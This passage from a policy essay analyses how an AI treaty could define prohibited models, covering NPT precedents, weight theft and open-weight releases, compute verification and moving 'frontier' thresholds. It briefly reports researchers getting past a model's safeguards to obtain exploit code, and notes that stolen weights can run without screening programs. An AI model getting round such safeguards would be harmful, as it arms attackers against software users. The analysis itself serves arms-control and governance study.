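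According to Hood, the Americans deliberately drafted ambiguous wording that might satisfy Moscow and still accommodate NATO's arrangements. They published their interpretation of it eight days after the treaty opened for signature, when 56 states had already signed. A Swedish diplomat said in 1999 that his country had signed without knowing about the American interpretation.

The American interpretation also held that the treaty would no longer apply once a decision was made to go to war, so allied crews could then take over the bombs. Hood rejects this because nothing in the text suspends the treaty in wartime, and a state that wants to leave has to follow the withdrawal procedure in Article X. Her argument is convincing because a ban on handing over control would achieve little if it lapsed as soon as someone wanted to use the weapons. She thinks interpretation cannot resolve the treaty's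 ambiguity about stationing, training and joint planning. An AI treaty should therefore define "control" and state that the definition applies in wartime.

### Why weights are unlike a stationed bomb

If the United States flew its bombs home from Belgium, Belgium would have none. A supplier cannot take back model weights in the same way. The file for a trillion-parameter model, about a terabyte, is 8 × 10¹² bits, and a connection that carries 10¹⁰ bits a second can copy it in

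(8 × 10¹²) ÷ 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds

or about 13 minutes. Since the supplier keeps the original, an inventory of weights, unlike one of plutonium, would still balance after a hundred thefts. Leasing loses its meaning too, since a borrower that "returns" a model may have kept a copy.

Running the copy takes little equipment. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the one-terabyte file fits on 13 of them. The MIRI draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen chips could not serve many users, but their owner would have complete control of the model. A state that holds a copy of the weights can therefore gain control much more easily than a state that hosts another country's bomb, because that country can guard and lock the bomb.

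### Seven routes to a model

Suppose a treaty forbids states from acquiring any model above a certain level of ability. The table lists seven ways a state could still get such a model, or much of the benefit of one.

| Route | Possession of weights | Control | Revocability | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloading open weights | Yes | The state | None | Low; the release is public but a download is not |
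| Buying a licensed copy | Yes | The state, subject to a contract | On paper only | Moderate; there is a seller and a payment |
| Receiving stolen weights | Yes | The state | None | Low; the original stays in place |
| Hosting a foreign company's model | On its soil, but in the company's hands | The company, unless the state copies the file | Good until the state copies the file | High for the data centre, low for copying |
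| Using a model remotely | No | The state directs it within the supplier's limits | High | High for the supplier, low for others |
| Training a smaller model on its outputs | Of the new model only | The state | The supplier can only stop further outputs | Moderate for the supplier |
| Fine-tuning a lawful model | Yes, already | The state | None | Low |

A clause modelled on "otherwise acquire" would cover a state that downloads, buys or steals the weights, since in each case the state has the file. Downloads make it harder to decide who counts as the state, because a government could get the weights from a private citizen who had downloaded them. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this by requiring each party to prohibit people on its territory from doing what the treaty forbids the party to do. An AI treaty would need a similar rule.

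A company whose weights are stolen has hardly "transferred" them, so a treaty that banned only transfers would let a supplier state tolerate careless security. The treaty would also have to include a duty to protect weights.

Hosting is the closest parallel to nuclear sharing. A company in one state runs its model in a data centre in another, perhaps to give local customers faster service. The host government has received the model if "transfer" includes moving the file across the border, but not if it means handing over control. The host's police can also enter the building, and if they copied the file while the machines kept running, the company might never find out. Encryption would help if the company kept the keys abroad, and a drafter could make that a condition of lawful hosting.

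Training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, known as distillation, gives the state no part of the supplier's model file. A treaty that lists forbidden models by name would not cover the new model, and one that forbids a level of ability would cover it only once it reached that level. Distillation looks more like assistance with manufacture than acquisition, and Articles I and II of the NPT cover the two separately. An AI treaty could require suppliers to refuse customers who collect outputs for training, but a business that processes millions of documents may produce a similar pattern of requests.

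A state that fine-tunes a model it may lawfully have is doing a form of post-training. If the resulting model is forbidden, the state has manufactured it, and limits on post-training are the natural remedy. Fine-tuning also makes a ban on possession harder to enforce. Inspectors could identify a forbidden file by its hash, a short code computed from its contents, but changing one parameter in a trillion produces a different hash. The ban would have to cover any model derived from a forbidden one, and someone would have to record which models were derived from which.

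### What a four-month lag would do to a ban on possession

Open-weight models are the most immediate problem for a possession ban, because a state can download them without stealing or buying anything. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on Epoch's capabilities index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

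To calculate the lag, the researchers took the highest-scoring open model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May and found the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. They used a lenient test, counting an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of statistical resamples of the scores. If the open model had to have the higher score outright, the average lag was six months.

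Epoch AI thinks even this may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on tests their developers cannot see and the leading companies do not always release their best models. The lag also depends on the skill. Open models trail by about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

A drafter who had drawn the line at GPT-5 when OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025 would have had somewhat longer before an open-weight model reached it. GPT-5 scores 150.0 on the index. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scores 151.6, a difference well within the margin of error. Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026, a little over eight months after GPT-5. From about that date, anyone with a good internet connection could have broken the ban by downloading the model in an afternoon.

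A ceiling on a state's own training would not have kept it from acquiring a model above that ceiling. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K2.5, took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, nearly six times the MIRI draft's limit, but a state that downloads it uses no training compute.

A possession ban that binds only the receiving states would therefore delay their access to frontier AI by months, not years. The suppliers would also have to promise not to publish model weights. Article I of the NPT forbids transferring nuclear weapons "to any recipient whatsoever", and publishing weights transfers a model to every recipient at once. China would have to make the same promise, since most of the strongest open models in the data came from Chinese developers. Even then, the promise would cover only future models.

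### When the United States treated access as an export

A remote user sends requests to a model on the supplier's computers, often through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. The user never receives the model's weights. Even so, for eighteen days in June 2026, the US government treated remote access to two models as an export.

Anthropic, an American AI developer, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

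Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, gives the legal basis. A letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before any export, re-export or domestic transfer of the models. It cited two powers:

- Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the department can impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
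- Under its export regulations, it can require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Neither power had been used this broadly before. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it could not already do so. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada asked a court to strike down the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority.

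Amazon researchers had prompted the order by finding a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it is right, the order cut off access to an ability that anyone could get from other models.

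On 26 June the department exempted some "trusted partners", their foreign staff and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and users got Fable 5 back the next day. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and to tell the government about malicious activity, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

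The order shows how easily remote access can be revoked. A single letter made a company withdraw its two newest models worldwide, which would be impossible with open-weight models. The order also shows that nationality is a poor criterion for restricting access. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that compliance goes well beyond people who log in directly, because companies build models into internal tools and agents that foreign staff may use without knowing which model is behind them. A treaty could more easily regulate access according to which organisation holds the account and which country it operates in.

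Fable 5 and Mythos 5 further complicate a definition based on weights, because they share the same underlying model. They differ in their safeguards, which in Fable's case include separate programs that screen requests and answers. To a remote customer they are two products, and Fable is much less useful for hacking. But a thief who took Fable's weights would also have the model underneath Mythos, and could run it without the screening programs.

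### Possession or independent control

A treaty could forbid a state either from having the weights or from running the model on its own authority. The two sample clauses below assume that another article defines a "prohibited model".

*Possession clause.* No Party shall possess the weights of a prohibited model, or of any model derived from one, or allow anyone on its territory to possess them.

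*Control clause.* No Party shall acquire independent control of a prohibited model. A Party has independent control if it can run the model without the continuing consent of a supplier that can observe and end that use.

The possession clause prohibits downloading, buying or stealing weights. Because it covers territory, it also prohibits hosting them, which avoids the NPT's dispute over stationing nuclear weapons in other states. It does not restrict remote use. A state's intelligence service could rent a foreign model and use it against other countries' networks, to the extent the supplier allowed, without possessing the weights. The state could also train a new model on the foreign model's outputs, as long as the new model stayed below the threshold. But a safety institute that kept an encrypted copy of the weights for research would be in breach.

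The control clause follows the British delegate's test and leaves a state free to host a foreign model, use it remotely, or even store the weights if the supplier kept the keys. This fits the danger better, because the danger depends on who can make the model act. But compliance is harder to check, because an inspector would have to establish who holds the keys and whether the supplier could cut off the service, perhaps by monitoring the chips.

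Consent also means less for a model than for a bomb. The British delegate was thinking of a government deciding whether to fire a weapon, whereas an AI company answers an enormous number of requests, and a program approves nearly all of them. To keep "continuing consent" from becoming a formality, the treaty would have to specify what the supplier must record, which uses it must refuse and how quickly it must be able to end the service. The treaty should also forbid a supplier to promise the keys in advance for use in a crisis, because such a promise would recreate NATO's wartime arrangement in a form nobody could reverse.

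The control clause makes sense only if somebody may lawfully hold the model, as the five nuclear-weapon states may hold bombs under the NPT. If every party gives up the same models, no lawful supplier exists to give consent, and the possession clause fits better. If only some parties may hold the models, the agreement would do well to use both ideas, as the NPT does when it forbids the transfer of weapons "or control over them." The other parties would then promise not to hold weights they can read and not to run the model without a supplier's consent. That would leave them with supervised remote access, which Anthropic's foreign customers lost overnight in June 2026.

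## Telling permitted from prohibited activity

A state that gives up large training runs can still run its existing models, and a state that gives up control of a model can still rent access to it. The permitted work uses the same buildings, and often the same chips, as the prohibited work would. An inspector has to tell the two kinds of work apart, and the owner of the facility has to let the inspector look closely enough to do so.

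### Detection and disclosure

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask why states have managed to limit some technologies with both civilian and military uses but not others. Nearly every weapon is related to a civilian technology, so dual use alone cannot explain the difference. They focus on two properties of a technology.

*Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian activity. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how people develop it, where they deploy it and how fast they could convert it. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It is low for long-range rockets, which do little besides carry satellites or warheads, and high for ships, which have many military and commercial uses.

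States need closer monitoring to detect cheating when civilian and military activities look alike. If the technology is also widely used, close monitoring reveals secrets unrelated to the treaty. For example, inspectors who visit a commercial drone factory to confirm that it makes no armed drones might also learn how its engineers design power systems, how many military drones the country could build in a war, and which buildings an enemy should bomb.

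The table shows the four combinations, with examples from the study.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Few obstacles to agreement (long-range missiles after 1970) | Agreements with limited inspections or none (warships, aircraft) |
| Hard to tell apart | Agreements with intrusive inspections (nuclear material, chemical weapons) | A "dead zone" where agreements usually fail (cyber weapons, satellites after 1970) |

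Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies, some in more than one period, for a total of 29 cases. They found strong support for their theory in 23 cases, moderate support in one and neutral results in five. They graded both the technologies and the outcomes themselves, which makes these totals weaker evidence than they appear. They counted motor vehicles as strong support because no agreement limits them, but governments had little apparent reason to want one.

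### How rockets became easier to control and satellites harder

Cases where a technology changed category are better evidence. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme and missile forces used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both. The Soviets refused, and the talks failed.

By the early 1970s, Soviet space rockets had become larger and still flew from well-known launch centres, while most missiles were in underground silos. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the two governments agreed to limits. Other researchers attribute this change more to better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that American intelligence analysts, in a 1971 estimate, attributed it to the growing physical differences between space rockets and missiles.

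Satellites became harder to control as their purposes became harder to identify. In the 1960s American intelligence could tell what most Soviet satellites were for, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty needed no inspections. Later spacecraft could dock with a satellite either to repair it or to sabotage it. In negotiations over anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans considered it a civilian vehicle but struggled to find a way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might help, but that the information they disclosed could create "an unacceptable risk".

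### Nuclear material and frontier AI compared

Vaynman and Volpe classify nuclear technology by the plants that make plutonium and enriched uranium, and military plants of this kind are hard to tell apart from peaceful ones. A finished bomb is easy to identify because it has no civilian version. Frontier AI has no equivalent of the finished bomb, because a completed model is itself dual-use.

They discuss AI only briefly, so the right-hand column below applies their criteria to current models.

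| Criterion | Making nuclear material | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Physical features | One plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material | One cluster of chips can serve almost any purpose |
| Development | Shared until work on the weapon begins | Largely shared, since the same training improves many skills |
| Deployment | A weapons programme can resemble a peaceful one | Military and civilian customers can use the same data centre |
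| Conversion | Weeks, if the rest of the bomb is ready | As little as a new instruction to the model |
| Range of uses | Narrow, mainly deterrence and electricity | Very wide in both realms |

An American official explained in 1967 that the NPT needed safeguards because a government could often locate another country's nuclear plants by itself, but could seldom learn what happened inside them without inspections. Governments can also often locate foreign data centres by themselves, but can seldom learn what happens inside them without inspections.

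States accepted nuclear inspections partly because inspectors learned little about anything besides nuclear activity. In 1967 West German officials worried that Moscow would use IAEA inspectors to steal nuclear industrial secrets. They did not mention any risk to their armed forces, and they recognised that inspections would reassure the Soviets that Bonn was not building a bomb. An inspector in an AI data centre, by contrast, might see work for banks, hospitals and intelligence agencies.

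Vaynman and Volpe conclude that attempts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges". They suggest that governments regulate behaviour instead, because its effects are easier to observe. However, this means responding after the damage is done. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* likewise recommends that governments control the most dangerous uses of AI instead of trying to stop AI altogether.

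The forecast goes further than the evidence because the study leaves out technologies that only enhance weapons, such as electricity, partly on the grounds that states gain little by limiting them. The researchers describe AI as an enabling technology too, so it lies partly outside the set they tested. Their theory is also about telling military from civilian uses, which a treaty on frontier AI need not do. It could forbid very large training runs by anyone, for any purpose. Inspectors would then have to tell large training runs from other computing, which is difficult but may be much easier than judging a model's purpose.

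### One model, two products

Permitted and prohibited activity are hard to separate by purpose because finding a flaw in a program takes the same skill whether the user wants to repair it or attack it. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are one model with different safeguards, both use this skill.

A treaty that allowed Fable and banned Mythos might work for remote customers, because Anthropic would run the safeguards. But no inspector could remove the hacking ability from the weights and leave the programming ability intact. When the US Commerce Department restricted both models in June 2026, it sorted users by nationality. Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration had mostly exempted emerging technologies from controls on foreigners inside the United States, because it worried about the effect on American business.

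The definition therefore determines what a state can keep. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* argues that if governments stopped companies from building more powerful models tomorrow, people would still have ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and that today's models could still transform science, medicine and the economy. This is true under a ceiling on training, which would let a hospital go on using the model it has and a drug company train small specialised ones.

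The state would also be able to keep its models up to date. By the rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the MIRI draft's limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training would let a developer give a model with 10¹¹ parameters

10²³ ÷ (6 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹¹ tokens

of new text in one run. That is enough for a great deal of recent medical research and software documentation. The state would lose whatever larger models might have discovered, and nobody can estimate that loss in advance.

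A ban on possession or capability requires a state to give up more, because the state loses the whole model. Remote access would reduce that loss if another party could lawfully hold the model.

The treaty's start date also matters. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) distinguishes between limits on training, post-training and inference, and notes that limits on training become less relevant once dangerous models exist. A training ceiling agreed in December 2026 would leave OpenAI's Astra running, with both its benefits and its hacking ability intact. To remove that ability, a government would also have to restrict inference.

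### What an inspector could check

A ban on possession is the hardest to inspect directly. Model weights are a file, so an inspector searching for them would need access to a country's storage systems, including those unrelated to AI. To confirm what a file was, the inspector might also have to read it, which would expose the developer's most valuable secret. Capability tests need similar access to the model, and their results can depend on the testing method.

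Compute is easier to observe from outside because large clusters need buildings, cooling and a lot of electricity, and inspectors can count the chips. From these signs, inspectors can tell how much computing a site could do, but not whether it is training a new model or running an old one.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes checks on chip use that would permit inference on existing models and rule out large-scale training. It warns that such checks can cover only the chips inspectors know about, and that better training data can make models more dangerous while leaving little for inspectors to detect. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that chips could report the amount of compute used in a way that others can verify without seeing the rest of the work.

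Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, compares two approaches. Inspectors could confirm that monitored chips only run permitted models, perhaps by repeating a sample of the computations and comparing the results. Or they could confirm that training stays within agreed limits, which is technically harder but lets some training continue. Lui warns governments not to rely too heavily on the inference-only approach, under which developers could not use monitored chips to train the medical and scientific models that a training ceiling nominally allows.

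Neither approach is ready. David (in Somerville) (2026) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. He says he is not an expert, but Barnett describes much the same fallback, in which states that did not trust the monitoring of chips could reveal everything their chips were doing, or switch them off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. A treaty that forbids only training could therefore make a state give up inference too, because nobody can tell the two apart well enough.

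### The covered chip cluster

The MIRI draft bases monitoring on computing power, regardless of what the computers are used for. Any group of AI chips above its 16-H100 limit is a "covered chip cluster" and must be kept in a monitored facility. The limit is measured in H100-equivalents so that it can apply to different types of chip. If a chip had two and a half times the computing power of an H100, an owner could keep six of them unmonitored (15 H100-equivalents) but not seven (17.5).

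This is a counting rule, which makes it fairly easy for a state to know in advance what the treaty requires. A hospital with 20 H100s has a covered cluster even if it only uses them to read scans, while a university with 12 does not, whatever it uses them for. Governments would find the chips through sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.

The cluster rule determines where inspectors may go, but once inside they still have to distinguish inference from training. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to the chips at first, while the parties develop tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips. These mechanisms could allow more kinds of lawful work with fewer visits. Scher and colleagues accept that verification may leak sensitive information.

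How hard it is to recognise a forbidden run depends partly on the ceiling. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that training Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. It would be very hard to do that, he said, while pretending to use the chips for something else. But the MIRI draft bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could reach in

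10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) ≈ 1.01 million seconds

or about twelve days, at the efficiency assumed earlier. A pause that forbids only models beyond today's frontier is therefore much easier to verify than a ceiling set below it. The lower ceiling gives more protection if smaller models turn out to be dangerous.

A treaty could instead limit the share of compute that companies use to make models more capable. As a stopgap, AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to use all their compute for inference. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a less drastic version, in which companies log every job their chips run and classify it as capabilities research or another use. In the paper's example, the limit reduces capabilities research from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers.

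According to the proposal, the basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown, but extra measures could hold the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, the error for a company with a million chips would be 60,000 chips. The IAEA has the same difficulty at large reprocessing plants, where a small percentage error can be a large amount of material. The proposal also needs to define "capabilities research", which is a less clear term than "training".

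### Chips that can run models but not train them

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired" pause on frontier training. Chip makers would produce inference-only chips instead of chips that can train frontier models. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley and one of the researchers, told Nautilus that these chips would restrict certain operations that training needs. Makers could also design the chips to run only models that had passed a safety standard.

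In the most literal version, a manufacturer would build one approved model's design and weights into a chip's circuits. Such chips exist, but companies have had little reason to buy them because a better model soon replaces the one in the chip. A pause in developing better models would remove that problem.

Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, say a pause in AI development could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient. Their proposal relies on there being few suppliers. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it gets its mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss. The version in Mint adds that countries could keep some training-capable chips in internationally governed "scientific preserves" for declared research.

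Rockets became easier to limit around 1970, when the civilian and military versions developed differently. Under the proposal, a government could create such a difference deliberately by requiring lawful chips to differ from forbidden ones. Inspectors could then examine a chip's design once instead of monitoring its use every day. This would also protect secrets, because inspectors who know that a chip cannot practically train a new model have less need to see the customer's work.

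The transition is the weakest part. Millions of training-capable chips already exist, and owners would need them until manufacturers had produced enough replacements. Eichengreen and colleagues would phase out these chips, but in Mint they concede the pause may fail without a complete enough census. They also warn that companies whose models were already approved could become privileged monopolists. Fithian says the tools for monitoring existing chips are still in development.

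The line between training and inference has become less clear. IFP's *The H20 Problem* argues that inference is now central to training. An inference-only chip could generate text for training another model without updating any parameters itself. Restricting chips to inference therefore limits the type of computation they can do better than it limits the purpose of that computation. The restriction would still make large-scale training much harder if governments also controlled the remaining training chips.

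Fithian and his colleagues assume that the United States and China both want to pause as long as each can confirm that the other is pausing. The method would give the two governments a way to keep a promise to pause, but it wouldn't persuade a government that doesn't want to pause.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors had to visit the site, and each visit was also a chance to spy. An article in War on the Rocks argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not technical results. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground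 tests.

The article applies this to a possible agreement between the United States and China. Each government would declare any training run above a compute threshold in advance and allow monitoring of it. A state would give up less than under a ceiling, because it could still carry out large runs, though not in secret. Even so, an inspector might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The same facts would show how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support military work.

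War on the Rocks argues that better technology does not simply remove this conflict. Software that is good at spotting a forbidden run is also good at working out other things from the same data. A series of reports on total compute alone might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially when combined with satellite images, hiring records and publications. A government also has to consider what a rival could learn from stored data using future AI systems.

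The article proposes "filterable" monitoring, in which inspectors receive the answer to the compliance question separately from everything else, and the inspected state can verify what they collected and kept. It acknowledges that nobody knows whether this would work against another state's intelligence service.

The log that Dean and Larsen propose would contain a lot to filter. In their example, an entry records the chip type, hours used, user, model and data, and one of the models is an unreleased preview. The public would see only the totals, but an auditor checking them would need at least some of the entries.

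However, a state can sometimes provide more assurance without giving up more secrecy. Inference-only chips would improve assurance by limiting what the owner can do, so some of what the state gives up would be flexibility. A government that runs secret military work on its chips might prefer that tradeoff, but a company that wants to train new medical models probably would not.

### How many accusations would be false

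Even accurate monitoring produces many false alarms when violations are rare. As an illustration, suppose inspectors monitor 2,000 sites for a year. One site breaks the rule, and the monitoring has a 90% chance of catching it. Each of the other sites has a 2% chance of setting off a false alarm.

False alarms: 1,999 × 0.02 ≈ 40

True alarms: 1 × 0.9 = 0.9

40 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 44 false alarms for each true one

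An alarm in this example has about a 2% chance of being correct. If governments treated every alarm as an accusation, they would soon stop believing the alarms, and an innocent state would have little reason to stay in the treaty. Governments would need a second check, such as a site visit, before accusing anyone. But about 40 of those visits would expose secrets at sites where no violation had occurred.

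A vaguer definition raises both error rates. Inspectors enforcing a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP know what to measure. If the rule forbids anything that "materially advances" AI towards superintelligence, more lawful work will look suspicious, and inspectors will be less sure of a real violation when they find one. The last two rows below use guesses to show how quickly the errors accumulate.

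| Definition | False alarm rate | Chance of catching the violation | False alarms | False alarms for each true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 2% | 90% | 40 | 44 |
| Vaguer | 5% | 80% | 100 | 125 |
| Very vague | 10% | 60% | 200 | 333 |

Inspectors can determine on a visit whether a training run exceeded a numerical limit, but their findings may not resolve a dispute about what the rule means. For example, the United States and Russia could disagree about whether a small experiment counts as a nuclear explosion even if they had identical data from it.

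A clear definition is even more valuable when inspections are limited. Suppose the real violation has set off an alarm and inspectors choose among the alarms at random. Under the clear definition there are about 41 alarms, so seven visits would include the violating site 17% of the time and three visits 7% of the time. Under the very vague definition there are about 201, and even seven visits would include it only 3.5% of the time. Inspectors would do better if they could tell which alarms were more serious, but a vague definition makes that harder too.

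## Choosing a fixed or a moving definition of "frontier"

A limit can be clear to inspectors and still go out of date. This is hard to avoid when the limit applies to "frontier" models, because the word describes a model's position relative to other models, which keep improving.

A drafter can draw three types of line:

- A fixed line is a set amount, such as 10²⁴ FLOP or a score of 150 on an agreed index.
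- A moving line depends on the best model of the day. It might cover every model within 10 points of the leader, or every model from the top three developers.
- A dated line refers to how things stood on a particular day. A treaty might forbid any model stronger than the best one in existence on 1 January 2027.

### The cut-off date in the NPT

The NPT recognizes a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The treaty opened for signature eighteen months after that date, so no government could qualify by rushing to test a bomb. China qualified because it had first tested one in 1964. India first tested one in 1974 and could join only by giving up its weapons.

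The Nonproliferation Treaty's cutoff date determines which states may keep nuclear weapons. It doesn't affect what other states give up, because Article II forbids them old and new bombs alike. SALT II did use a date to define what it prohibited, since its cap on warheads per missile depended on tests up to 1 May 1979.

An AI treaty could let a state go on training frontier models if one of its companies had trained a model above a certain size by a given date. That date would have to be in the past, because announcing one in advance would start a race to qualify. A treaty could also use a date to limit the models themselves, by banning any that are better than the best one that existed then. This would work much like a fixed line, except that the parties wouldn't have to agree on a number. They would still have to know which model was best on that date, and its developer might not have released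 it.

### Relative wording in current rules

Governments have already accepted moving definitions. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, described frontier AI by comparison with the most advanced models of the day. The EU AI Act similarly defines the capabilities that create systemic risk, although its compute threshold is fixed. California's SB 53, by contrast, defines a frontier model by a fixed amount of training compute.

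OpenAI's Preparedness Framework compares new models with a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. If it compared them with last year's models instead, each new model might seem to add only a little danger, however much had built up over the years.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models fixed and moving compute thresholds would cover. It projects total AI compute, growing about fourfold a year, and divides the share used for training among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. About 30 public models had passed a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by April 2025. The median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. A moving threshold that covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run would instead take in a steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

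The steady count is useful to a regulator that has to hire staff, but models also drop out of the category. Kumar and Manning cite growth of four to five times a year in the compute used for frontier models. At 4.5 times a year, a model that sets the record leaves the category after

ln 10 ÷ ln 4.5 ≈ 1.5 years

A threshold tied to the largest training run can also miss the most capable model, as the smaller training run for GPT-5 showed. Continuing the earlier trend would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) found in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the large gains of 2025 came mostly without larger training runs.

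### Fixed and moving lines on Epoch's index

GPT-5 scores exactly 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of general ability, because Epoch uses that model to set the scale. A threshold of 150 therefore means "as capable as GPT-5".

Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Its trend, fitted to models released up to June 2026, predicted a top score of 165.3 for early September. GPT-6 Astra, released that week, scored 167.

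| Date | Leading model | Score | Points above a line fixed at 150 | Line 10 points behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 0 | 140.0 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 5.1 | 145.1 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 11.7 | 151.7 |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 12.5 | 152.5 |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 167 | 17 | 157 |

The fixed line was 17 points below the frontier after 13 months. By mid-August 2026, 40 models from ten developers, four of them Chinese, had scored above 150. A state that had promised to stay below GPT-5's level would have given up a capability that was rare in August 2025 but fairly common a year later.

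At 14 points a year, a line 10 points behind the leader is a delay of

10 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 8.6 months

The best open-weight models trail by about four months on Epoch's estimate, so this line would normally forbid them, but a new leading model can change that. Epoch's latest table gives Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.0, slightly below the earlier figure. When Moonshot released K2.6 on 20 April 2026, the leader was GPT-5.4 Pro at 158.6, which put the line at 148.6 and made K2.6 illegal. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which raised the line to 151.7 and made K2.6 legal.

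Astra's release would have had a larger effect. Of the models Epoch had scored by mid-August, 31 were within 10 points of the leader at the time. After Astra scored 167, only ten of those 31 were still within 10 points of the lead, two of them by less than half a point, so about twenty models would have become lawful at once without anyone changing them.

A limit stated in months has a similar problem. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that DeepSeek described its V4 model as three to six months behind the leaders. V4-Pro scored 149.2 on Epoch's index, a level GPT-5 had passed more than eight months earlier. A rule requiring a six-month delay would therefore prohibit V4 by DeepSeek's own estimate but allow it by Epoch's score.

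Defining the frontier by developers' rank is no more stable. In mid-August Moonshot was third on the index at 157.3 and Google fourth at 157.1, a difference far smaller than the margin of error. A treaty covering the top three developers would have bound Moonshot but not Google.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on Epoch's index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. If training Astra took four to six months, as Fithian estimates, the line could easily have moved two or three times during that run. The parties would also have to name the index. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in November on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which has its own scale.

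### What each line does to the bargain

Under a fixed line, every party that accepts it stops at the same level, and a ministry can tell a laboratory today what will be illegal in three years. But the disadvantages of a fixed line grow over time. If some states remain outside the treaty, or keep a right to go further, the gap between them and everyone else widens by about 14 points a year on the present trend, which makes cheating more tempting. Cheating also gets easier as algorithms improve and open-weight models pass the line.

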